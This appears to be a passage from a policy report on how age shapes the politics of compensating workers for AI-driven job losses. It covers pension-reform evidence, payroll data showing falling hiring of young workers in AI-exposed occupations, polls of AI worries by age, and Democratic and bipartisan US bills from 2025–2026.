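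Marius Busemeyer, Achim Goerres and Simon Weschle (2009) studied opinions instead of budgets. They used a 1996 survey in which people in 14 rich countries said whether the government should spend more or less in several areas, after a reminder that much higher spending might mean higher taxes. They compared how well age and income predicted the answers. Age mattered considerably. For education, a person's stage of life predicted answers better than income did, and older people were less keen on spending.

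The age gap varied widely between countries, even on the same policy, and it was larger in the United States than in most others across all the policies. If ageing had a fixed effect on what people want, countries should not differ so much. Something in each country, perhaps how it pays for schools or whether its benefits go to everyone, makes age matter more or less. A single survey also cannot show whether people change their minds as they get older or whether those born in the 1920s always had different views from those born in the 1960s.

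James Poterba (1997) found that American states with more older residents spent less on each schoolchild between 1960 and 1990. The effect was larger where the old and the young were of different races, which suggests that older voters were more willing to pay for children they saw as part of their own group. Some later studies of smaller areas found weaker effects. Retirees may also move to towns with low school taxes, which would make age look more important than it is in comparisons between places.

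Vlandas has the strongest evidence on inflation. In *Grey Power and the Economy* (2018), he found that older people dislike inflation more than younger people do, that parties in European countries with more older people have more orthodox economic programmes, and that inflation is lower where the population is older. The last result holds among 21 rich countries and in a larger sample of 175. These findings fit his theory but, as Alexander-Shaw objects, rich countries grew older at the same time as they made their central banks independent. No statistical adjustment fully separates two trends that move together.

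More recent work on reforms also finds that age matters less than the theory predicts. Roel Beetsma and colleagues (2020) collected pension reforms in rich countries since 1970 and found that governments responded more to the business cycle than to changes in the expected age of the population. They tended to expand pensions in good years and cut them in bad ones, when a recession made the slow, predictable problem of an ageing population urgent.

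### When pension cuts last

Increases in the pension age, which are often cited against the gerontocracy argument, are weaker evidence than they seem because people who have already retired lose nothing from them. In May 2025 the Danish parliament voted 81 to 21 to raise the age to 70 from 2040, for people born after 1970. Retirees may even gain, since more people will be paying in, so a parliament that cared only about older voters could have passed the same law.

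Cuts that affect people who are already retired are a better test, and governments have made those too. Britain let the state pension fall behind earnings for thirty years while its population aged. Germany's pension level fell by about five percentage points after 2000 because the government slowed the yearly increases for current as well as future pensioners. Both countries made these cuts through the formula for annual increases, so pensions rose by less than wages but rarely fell in cash terms. The winter fuel cut, in contrast, took away a visible payment.

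| Cut | Time before it took effect | Who lost | Who agreed to it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German pension age to 67, 2007 | 5 years, complete after 24 | People aged about 60 or less | CDU/CSU and SPD | In force, with an exemption since 2014 for people with 45 years of contributions |
| French pension age from 62 to 64, 2023 | About 6 months | People under 62 | Government, without a final vote in the National Assembly | Suspended in December 2025 |
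| British winter fuel payment, 2024 | Weeks | About 9 million current pensioners | Labour alone | Mostly reversed after one winter |
| Danish pension age to 70, 2025 | 15 years | People born after 1970 | Large cross-party majority | In force |
| British triple lock, 2026 | Three and a half years | Pensioners from 2030 | Labour, with cross-party talks on care | Not yet law |

Delaying a loss gives people time to plan, but it also moves the loss past the next election and onto people who are not yet thinking about retirement. When the main parties agree on the change, angry voters have no obvious party to switch to. Denmark had both delay and agreement. A cross-party deal in 2006 tied the pension age to life expectancy, and parliament confirms each increase fifteen years ahead. Even so, the higher age led to the Arne pension, which lets people with long working lives retire early.

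The French reform had neither a long delay nor an agreement. It also did not affect retirees, the age group least opposed to it. Working-age people and their unions led the protests, and the parties that had opposed the reform forced a later government to suspend it. If older voters decided pension policy, this reform should have been one of the safest in Europe.

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and there are exceptions. Italy raised its pension ages with almost no notice in December 2011, when investors would not lend to it at a rate it could afford. Most of that reform has survived, although later governments opened temporary ways around it. In a financial crisis, voters may accept a reform that would elsewhere need delay and agreement, because they see no alternative.

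Governments protect people who already receive a benefit even when it is not a pension, as Congress did when it let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse, so protecting current pensioners is not necessarily a policy for the old. New claimants usually lose first, and for any benefit that depends on work they are younger on average than the people already drawing it.

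## Which age groups AI affects first, and what each wants done

Past compensation schemes mostly paid people who already had a job or a pension to lose, many of them over 50. AI seems to be affecting young workers first. In the United States the clearest losses so far are among people aged 22 to 25, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them.

### What payroll records show

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records up to June 2026. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI can do or speed up. Software developers are in the most exposed group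 and cleaners are in the least exposed.

They found that employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022 there were 89 in 2026, 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 per cent.

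Experienced workers show no such gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI grew by about 10 per cent. Base pay has grown at about the same rate in more and less exposed jobs for workers of every age. The pay figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on what people ask its model Claude to do, which separates handing over a task from getting help with one. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand over the task. This link weakens steadily with age and is close to zero above 40. One explanation is that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and worse at what people learn over years on the job. The researchers'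 own test gives this some support but doesn't settle it.

The rate at which young workers left their jobs, through resignation or layoff, has fallen since 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. The difference was in hiring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an occupation hires 250 people aged 22 each year and they all stay. It then has 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25. If firms cut hiring to 200 a year, that number falls to 950 after one year and 800 after four, a drop of 20 per cent without anyone losing a job.

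From the fifth year, the shortfall moves into the 26-to-30 group. This shift may already have begun. Employment of people aged 26 to 30 grew 5 to 7 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, though only the larger estimate is clearly different from zero.

### Doubts about the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these figures as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may have struggled in recent years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. When the researchers adjusted for each occupation's share of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 points to 9. In a second sample it fell from 19 points to 6, which they could not distinguish from zero. But the adjustment may also remove some of AI's effect, which should be largest in jobs with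 many graduates if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people acquire at college.

Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Young people's employment in them, relative to the least exposed occupations, rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, which had ended by November 2022. The other 17 came later, when a return to pre-pandemic levels should already have been complete.

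National surveys show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial firms but differ on education, health and public administration, where the Census survey has young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. The firms in the ADP sample are also larger than average, so some of the missing young people may work at small firms that it does not cover. The 19 per cent figure probably overstates the national gap.

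Some researchers blame other causes. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of what looks like an AI effect. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on payroll data and still found a link with AI. Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI were deteriorating before ChatGPT. Rodgers and Kassens point to low hiring and firing, which is hardest on people trying to enter the labour market. Tucker's study for the Census Bureau, however, found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records.

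Researchers also disagree somewhat about layoffs. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues used California unemployment insurance claims and found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI. If that holds up, AI is also creating displaced workers in the usual sense, people who lose jobs they already had.

The evidence for the age pattern is stronger than the evidence for its cause. This matters for compensation because a benefit that covered only losses due to AI, as Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) did for trade, would require officials to decide whether AI caused the losses at each firm. Economists have not settled that question for the country as a whole.

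### Older workers after a job loss

Older workers seem safer for now, but they do worse if they lose a job. Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025), in *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, studied American men between 2010 and 2019 and report similar results for women. Unemployed college graduates aged 21 to 34 took just under three months on average to find work, and those aged 55 to 69 took about two months longer. Older workers also changed employer, occupation and industry less often, so they might struggle to leave a shrinking field.

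Older workers were less likely to become unemployed in the first place, however. A larger share also worked in occupations where AI may complement people and pay could rise for those who learn to use it. The job-search data all predate ChatGPT, so they show how older people cope with losing a job in general. Older participants in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) also found work less often than younger ones.

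A 24-year-old is more likely to have trouble getting a job in an occupation exposed to AI, while a 58-year-old who loses such a job may never get another.

### Who counts as displaced

Most American programs for people without work are designed for people who used to have a job. To check whether someone has worked enough to get unemployment insurance, most states count wages from the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. A student who graduated in May 2026 and claimed in July would have needed wages earned between April 2025 and March 2026. A campus job generally does not count, because colleges don't pay unemployment tax on their own students' work. A summer job may count, but leaving it to go back to classes is usually treated as quitting, which disqualifies the claim.

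Applying the rules of the main programmes to three invented people shows how much depends on having had a job:

| Programme | Graduate, 23, never hired | Support agent, 24, laid off after a year | Bookkeeper, 58, laid off after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | No | Yes | Yes |
| TAA, if Congress reopened it and covered AI | No | Yes, if the group won certification | Yes, if the group won certification |
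| Wage insurance under the old rules | No | No, because under 50 | Yes, in a new job below the salary limit |
| Disability insurance | No, for lack of a work record | Only if ill health ruled out almost any job | Possibly, if ill health ruled out bookkeeping |

If Congress copied the design of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for AI, nearly all the money would go to people who had already held jobs. A typical recipient would probably be about 50, as with TAA, even though young people were the first to lose out. The main American exception to this focus on past workers is the 2020 pandemic programme, which covered a few people with no work history.

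People who have never had a job do not appear in weekly unemployment claims, so claims could stay low while entry-level hiring fell sharply. A programme could reach the graduates among them only by paying for something other than job loss, such as training, job search or an employer's decision to hire.

Legislators have little electoral reason to close the gap, since under-30s cast only about a tenth of the votes in November 2026. Their parents vote far more often, and some have an unemployed graduate living at home. It is unknown how much that influences their votes.

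### Who expects job losses, and who fears for their own job

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI and work. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 per cent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 per cent in April 2025. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports a Gallup poll in which 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

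In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71 per cent of respondents thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs within 20 years, compared with 64 per cent in 2024. Among under-30s the share rose from 61 to 73 per cent, level with people aged 30 to 64, while those aged 65 and over were a little less likely to expect losses. Pew's article on the survey, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026), describes young adults' concern as rising. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that 55 per cent of under-30s are now more concerned than excited, and that the European Commission has found the same fear among younger workers.

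Other polls differ on which age group worries most. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July. CBS News (2026) polled 2,058 adults in May. AIPI, an advocacy group that wants more regulation of AI, polled 1,007 likely voters in June for its *AI Crosstabs* (2026).

| Opinion | Poll and age bands | Youngest band | Second band | Third band | 65 and over |
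|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative impact on employment and jobs over ten years | Annenberg: 18–29, 30–49, 50–64, 65+ | 69% | 57% | 60% | 50% |
| AI will decrease the number of jobs | CBS News: under 30, 30–44, 45–64, 65+ | 57% | 65% | 70% | 66% |
| Worried about losing own job or hours to AI | Annenberg, as above | 29% | 44% | 28% | 8% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, as above | 74% | 64% | 67% | 70% |
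| Support a formal safety review of advanced AI models | AIPI: 18–34, 35–49, 50–64, 65+ | 44% | 69% | 66% | 74% |

Under-30s are the most pessimistic group in the Annenberg survey and the least pessimistic in the CBS one. Question wording may explain part of the difference, since someone can expect as many jobs as now but expect them to be worse or harder to get. Each survey also has only a few hundred people in its youngest group, so an error of several points is quite likely. Party makes at least as much difference as age in the CBS poll, where 74 per cent of Democrats expected fewer jobs, compared with 56 per cent of Republicans.

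People in their thirties and forties worry most about their own jobs. The figure for older people is only 8 per cent mostly because of retirement, since 73 per cent of them said they were not working. Among people with a job, about 33 per cent of those aged 18 to 29 are worried, compared with 48 per cent of those aged 30 to 49, 40 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The lower figure for young workers than for the middle-aged is consistent with payroll evidence that young workers in exposed occupations have mostly kept their jobs. Middle-aged workers worry more even though their employment in those occupations has grown, perhaps because they have more to lose, with mortgages and children to pay for.

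*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Workers aged 41 and under thought it considerably more likely that AI would replace their job than older workers did. The younger group includes people in both their twenties and their thirties, so the result does not necessarily contradict Annenberg's. Jacobs works at Google DeepMind, which paid for the survey. The pollster reached the Indian respondents online, and most were graduates.

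Workers who expect AI to replace their job do not always fear it. Among such workers in Jacobs's survey, roughly half of those who valued their job mainly for purpose, company or status thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23 per cent of those who worked mainly for the money.

Young people's views of AI are also more mixed than the job figures suggest. In January 2026, Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that 45 per cent of voters under 30 felt AI had helped them personally and 28 per cent felt it had harmed them. But in Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios notes that research puts the share of job losses from AI lower. Several people can also know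 the same laid-off worker, so the figure is a poor guide to how many jobs have been lost.

### Regulation, retraining and taxes

Most people in every age group want more regulation, but polls disagree about whether the young or the old want it most. In the Annenberg survey, the youngest and oldest groups are the most likely to think the government has done too little, but the age groups differ by at most ten points. The parties differ more, with 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans holding that view. In the AIPI poll, the parties barely differ, but support for a formal safety review is 30 points higher among people aged 65 and over than among those aged 18 to 34.

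The AIPI question was about government checks on advanced models before release, and mentioned the risk of red tape and slower innovation. A 25-year-old could oppose such checks and still think the government has failed to act on jobs. Only 215 respondents were under 35, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found some evidence that older people favour AI regulation more than younger people do. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and China, and asked how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Agreement rose with age, education and income. It did not differ by occupation, although some occupations are much more exposed to AI than others.

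Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals, varying the features at random to measure how much each one mattered. People were about 12 points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety before innovation. When the proposals concerned AI at work, they had no clear preference between government and company control. None of the proposals included help for people who lose their jobs, so the experiment did not measure support for it.

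Working Families Power, an advocacy group allied with the left-wing Working Families Party, commissioned the one poll that asked directly about retraining, a survey of 2,511 working-class registered voters. According to The New Republic, at least 80 per cent wanted the government to support retraining for people who lose jobs to AI, and wanted companies that replace workers with AI to give notice and pay a tax towards the retraining. The article gives no figures by age. The poll also did not sample better-off voters, who might be less keen, and support tends to fall once opponents describe what a tax would cost.

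Workers at risk may not want retraining as much as such polls imply. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) reviewed earlier research on automation in *Rage Against the Machine?*. Most of the studies found that people more at risk from technology were more in favour of cash support such as unemployment benefits, but only a handful found the same for training. That would make sense especially for older workers, who have less time to benefit from a course.

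Age could also affect the cost of compensation because older workers may want more of their salary replaced. Workers in Jacobs's survey stated what share of their current salary they would need as a guaranteed income to leave their job voluntarily. Among those who would accept 120 per cent or less, the average was 73 per cent at ages 18 to 29 and 78 per cent at 55 and over. A fifth of workers refused even 120 per cent. The age difference is small and the offer was hypothetical, but workers of 55 and over who lose their jobs may find the usual benefits less adequate than younger workers do.

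Voters may doubt that any of this will happen. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities in every age group doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI.

### Whether exposure to AI lowers support for redistribution

Exposure to AI could make workers less supportive of a bigger safety net, even though it may threaten their income. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used surveys and experiments in Western Europe and found less support for redistribution among people in occupations more exposed to AI. They were also less likely to support the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. The author suggests that these workers expect higher pay from AI to outweigh the risk to their jobs. If so, they would expect to pay for a compensation scheme without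 collecting from it.

This is plausible for people who already have secure jobs in exposed occupations, and experienced American workers have so far kept theirs. But studies of this kind classify people by the work they do, so they most easily miss the people who may have lost most from AI. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as unexposed, and one without a job may not have an occupation to classify.

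Haslberger and colleagues ran an experiment with a different result. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age people in Britain three office tasks: improving an email, judging two arguments and answering questions on a difficult text. They encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The ChatGPT users did not become more afraid for their jobs, and they had a better opinion of AI afterward. Yet they supported social policy more than the others did and placed themselves further to the left. The researchers suggest that people saw AI as good for themselves but worried about what it would do to others.

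The experiment is better evidence of cause because it assigned ChatGPT use at random. But it measured opinions immediately after half an hour's work, among people who already had ChatGPT accounts when most Britons did not. The European study covers people's actual jobs, but those jobs also differ in pay and education, and better-paid people tend to want less redistribution anyway. Neither study shows what happens to people's opinions when their colleagues begin losing their jobs to AI.

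Jacobs offers partial evidence from 1,498 British workers. Those who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more likely to think the political system "rigged". Many also leaned more towards redistribution, especially those who worked mainly for the money or for a sense of purpose. Differences by age were modest. Younger workers motivated by pay were furthest to the left on economic questions. For workers over 41, fear of replacement was linked to more support for redistribution mainly among those who valued the company of colleagues. These are correlations, and general pessimism may explain both the fear of AI and the political views.

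People reminded of the threat from AI often want to slow the technology down rather than compensate those it harms. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of AI doing their most frequent core task. The videos increased their support for regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. An earlier experiment by Gallego and colleagues had a similar result. American unions likewise preferred limiting imports to compensating the workers whom imports harmed.

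### Whether worry turns into pressure

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 to test whether politicians could rally voters around AI. Some participants first read an invented political statement about AI and automation that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. Among those who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent said they would sign a petition on the subject.

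The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted government intervention by 6.7 points and the balanced one raised it by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who read the optimistic or balanced statement also became about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The balanced statement therefore made people more supportive of intervention but less willing to act on that view, which the researchers think helps explain why parties have said so little about AI. They adjusted for age, so their figures are averages and do not show whether the young or the old respond more.

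About 43 per cent of survey respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent went to the website and signed it. That is a reason to discount the 80 per cent support for retraining and for taxing companies that replace workers with AI, since agreeing with a pollster takes even less effort than signing a petition.

The experiment took place before most of the recent rise in concern, and people have since found a more concrete target in data centres. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49 to 61 per cent between spring and summer 2026. It reached 70 per cent among people aged 18 to 29 and 57 per cent among those aged 65 and over. Opponents of a data centre can contest its site and planning decision, but people worried about entry-level hiring have nothing so specific to contest.

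## The AI worker bills of 2025 and 2026

Republican and Democratic voters have similar expectations about AI and jobs. In a February poll reported by PYMNTS, 63 per cent of Americans and 62 per cent of Republicans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs. In Congress, however, Republicans have joined bills to collect information about AI's effects on work, while the bills that would spend large sums on workers come from Democrats, who introduced most of them in the months before the November 2026 elections.

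These are the main bills that would pay for something:

| Bill | Introduced by | Who could benefit | What triggers help | Who pays | Ages likely to gain most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce of the Future Act, 2025 | Blunt Rochester, Hirono, Schiff (all D) | Teachers, and workers most affected by AI | A grant award | General budget | Working age |
| National Workforce Transition Fund Act, July 2026 | Warner (D) | Students and workers | Enrolling in training | Federal fund, with some trainees paying a third | Young and mid-career |
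| AI Tax and Work Protection Act, August 2026 | Casar (D) | Adults hired into new jobs | A grant to create the job | Tax on AI use | Possibly the young |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act, September 2026 | Kelly (D) | Workers, jobseekers and communities | Job loss, training or national service | AI industry | Entry-level and mid-career |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, October 2026 | Wyden, Schumer, Bennet, Warren (all D) | Unemployed people, including gig workers | Job loss, with longer benefits in a downturn | Unemployment insurance, plus a proposed data-centre tax | Older workers from longer benefits, the young from a new allowance |

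The last column is an inference from how each kind of help works.

### Wyden's unemployment insurance bill

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, released the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act as a draft on 23 October 2026. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the draft would set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more kinds of workers and make benefits last longer in a downturn. It would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people the ordinary system leaves out, and a programme called Transition Wages for people who retrain after losing a job to AI.

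*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 per cent, compared with up to 26 weeks now. The increase would be smaller in states with high unemployment, where an existing programme can already add 13 or 20 weeks.

The US unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). In a labour force of about 170 million, a rate of 8.5 per cent would mean roughly 7.7 million more unemployed people. Since 1970 the national rate has been that high only in 1975, from late 1981 to late 1983, from 2009 to 2011, and for a few months in 2020, each time during or after a recession.

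A fall in hiring alone would probably never reach the trigger. If AI kept a million people in their early twenties from finding work, and all of them kept looking, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.6 points, to 4.6 per cent. In practice it would rise by less, because some would take other jobs, go back to college or stop looking, and so would not count as unemployed. A trigger based on unemployment among people under 25 would be reached much sooner.

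Longer benefits mostly help people who take a long time to find another job, who tend to be older. The federal minimums could matter more in ordinary times, because some states have shortened their benefits. A national floor of 26 weeks, if the final bill contains one, would more than double the limit in Florida and North Carolina, which pay for at most 12 weeks when unemployment is low. That would help laid-off workers of every age, whatever caused the layoff.

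The jobseeker's allowance is the most important part for young people. Wyden's bill builds on one that he and Bennet introduced in 2025. According to a summary from Senator Bennet's office (2025), the allowance in the earlier bill would be open to any unemployed worker outside the ordinary system, including "new entrants to the labor force". That bill, the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), also has sections on the period over which states count wages, the minimum amount of past work and student workers, the rules that usually shut out recent graduates. If the 2026 bill keeps this design, a 23-year-old who has never had a job could claim benefits, which has hardly ever been possible in the United States.

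Transition Wages is closer to Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Blake reports that it would give people up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain, but also cites an account in which income support could last two years. The two figures may count different things, since a worker could draw ordinary benefits first. The bill would also test tuition aid for people in job training. Only people who lost a job because of AI would qualify, so someone would have to decide whether AI was the cause, as Labor Department investigators once did for imports. The jobseeker's allowance avoids that problem because it depends only on being out of work.

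Wyden put the funding in a separate bill. A white paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) proposed in August to end investment tax breaks for data centres and charge their operators a new excise tax. Thomson Reuters describes the excise as a tax on gross receipts, and NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* reports a rate in the low single digits. Since companies would pay it, older voters would have less reason to object than to a tax on every adult, though operators would presumably pass some of the cost on to customers. Data centres are also unpopular with voters of all ages. But because the tax and the benefits are in separate bills, Congress could pass the tax and spend the revenue on something else, or pass the benefits and borrow to pay for them.

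### Kelly, Casar and Warner

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September 2026. It would set up a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Kelly had proposed the idea a year earlier as an "AI Horizon Fund" with contributions from the top AI companies, ESG Dive reported.

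The bill would help people at several stages of working life. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, says it would pay for career changes, new businesses and better unemployment benefits (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). He thinks its expansion of national service jobs could give experience to entry-level workers whom AI is "squeezing out". These jobs are best suited to the hiring slowdown because people who have never worked could take them.

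The presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers endorsed the bill, along with an Arizona local of the food workers' union. These supporters are better organised than any group that the young people who are not being hired could assemble themselves. As with TAA's coalition, though, few of the unions' current members work in the occupations where young people's employment has fallen most. Whether the unions make AI compensation a priority may depend on whether AI affects their own members' jobs.

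In the House, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* on 6 August 2026. The bill would tax the use of tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process, and create a Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would award grants to create jobs instead of paying benefits. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a private bill tracker, the jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health cover comparable to a federal employee's, and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. The summary describes the recruits only as adults, so a graduate with no work history might qualify, as might a 58-year-old. Whether the older worker got a job would depend on who won the grants and whom they hired.

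Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii was planning something similar in February 2026, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). A tax on AI companies' revenues would fund retraining, with a living stipend and health benefits, and subsidise state and local governments that employed displaced workers. Other Democrats want to tax the electricity that data centres use. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposes taking shares in AI companies and paying dividends to the public.

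Senator Mark Warner of Virginia's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* would create a national board to support training for workers affected by AI and other new technology. According to PolicyRisk, the fund would pay for state training programmes, individual training accounts, and services such as child care and transport. Selected students and people already in work would pay a third of the cost when they enrolled, and another third if they dropped out.

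TAA charged trainees nothing for courses, which cost an average of about 13,700 dollars in 2021. For a course at that price, a trainee under Warner's bill would pay about 4,570 dollars at the start, and 9,130 in total if they dropped out. The charge would discourage people from enrolling in courses they don't intend to finish, but it would also discourage people with no savings and older workers with few years left to earn the money back.

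### No wage insurance and no age limits

These proposals do not include wage insurance, as far as their sponsors describe them. Transition Wages, despite its name, supports workers' incomes during retraining and does not top up lower pay in a new job. Warner's bill pays for courses and Casar's for newly created jobs, and Sperling's detailed endorsement of Kelly's bill does not mention wage insurance. The bill to revive TAA would presumably restore wage insurance, but only for people who lost work to trade.

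This is a strange omission, given how well TAA's wage insurance worked for people aged 50 and over. Perhaps the programme was too small to be noticed, or perhaps Democrats dislike subsidising lower-paid jobs. Wage insurance would also help with a gap that Ashley Nunes, a researcher at Harvard Law School, described in Bloomberg Government's *AI Poses Job Threats While State Lawmakers Move With Caution*. Unemployment insurance does little for people who keep their jobs but lose some pay because AI has taken over part of the work. Wage insurance would have to be redesigned to reach them, because it ordinarily covers only people who move to another job.

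None of the bills in the table appears to set an age limit either. If sponsors were mainly seeking older voters' support, they might have offered something like the over-65 tax deduction or an early pension. Instead, sponsors of the newest proposals have made some effort to include people at the start of their careers. But bills are easy to introduce, so they are better evidence of what Democrats think sounds attractive than of what Congress would fund.

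### Bills to measure the problem

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 brief by Mittal and Manning for the research organisation GovAI, counted six bills between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly addressed AI's effects on the labour market. It found that their two main priorities were improving data and supporting training through pilots, grants and employer tax credits.

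The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Warner, would make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The government would publish the results (Senator Warner's office, 2026).

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act is broader. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in December 2025 with two other Republicans and two Democrats as co-sponsors. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), it would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub at the Labor Department and track how workers move between jobs that AI affects. Employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

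Another bill, the Economy of the Future Commission Act, would create a commission to recommend changes to training, unemployment insurance and taxes within 13 months. A Republican and a Democrat introduced the House version together, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site.

GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. An employer that cuts staff after buying new software may also have lost customers, and has little to gain from publicly blaming AI. If benefits depended on the stated cause, workers would want their employer to blame AI, and a company that expected to pay more tax would want to deny it. New York has asked employers about automation on its layoff notices since 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* reported that none had yet cited AI.

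Layoff reports would also miss what seems to be the main effect on young workers. At a Senate hearing on the PREPARE Act in July 2026, the economist Liya Palagashvili said that the figures for young workers in exposed fields were "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs". She added that part of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out. Palagashvili suggested adding each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already send to the government, to show which jobs were growing or shrinking. Those records would reveal when a firm stopped hiring junior programmers without laying anyone off.

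### Measurement wins both parties, money wins one

At least three bills to measure or study AI's effects have sponsors from both parties, while all five money bills in the table came from Democrats. But senators choose what to sponsor, so the Democrats behind the money bills may differ in other ways from those who work with Republicans.

Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) compared Banks's bill with the Workforce of the Future Act, which appeared at about the same time and also called for better data. The second bill would have authorised up to 160 million dollars for teachers and 90 million for workers affected by AI. According to FedScoop, its sponsors were three Senate Democrats, while Banks's bill, which focused on data, attracted support from both parties. Warner's layoff-reporting bill had a Republican partner, but his training fund had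 no co-sponsors, even from his own party, according to PolicyRisk.

The pattern holds, though training is a partial exception because Republicans support some of it. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) found that many of the recent proposals centred on training. Timing also matters, because Democrats wrote most of the expensive bills when Republicans controlled Congress and an election was close, so they had little reason to trim the bills to win Republican votes. Republicans have voted for compensation when a shock was sudden and spread across the country, as in the pandemic.

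Bipartisan support has not helped much so far, either. By late July the PREPARE Act had only reached a subcommittee hearing, which its own sponsor chaired.

### Compensation in 33 parliaments

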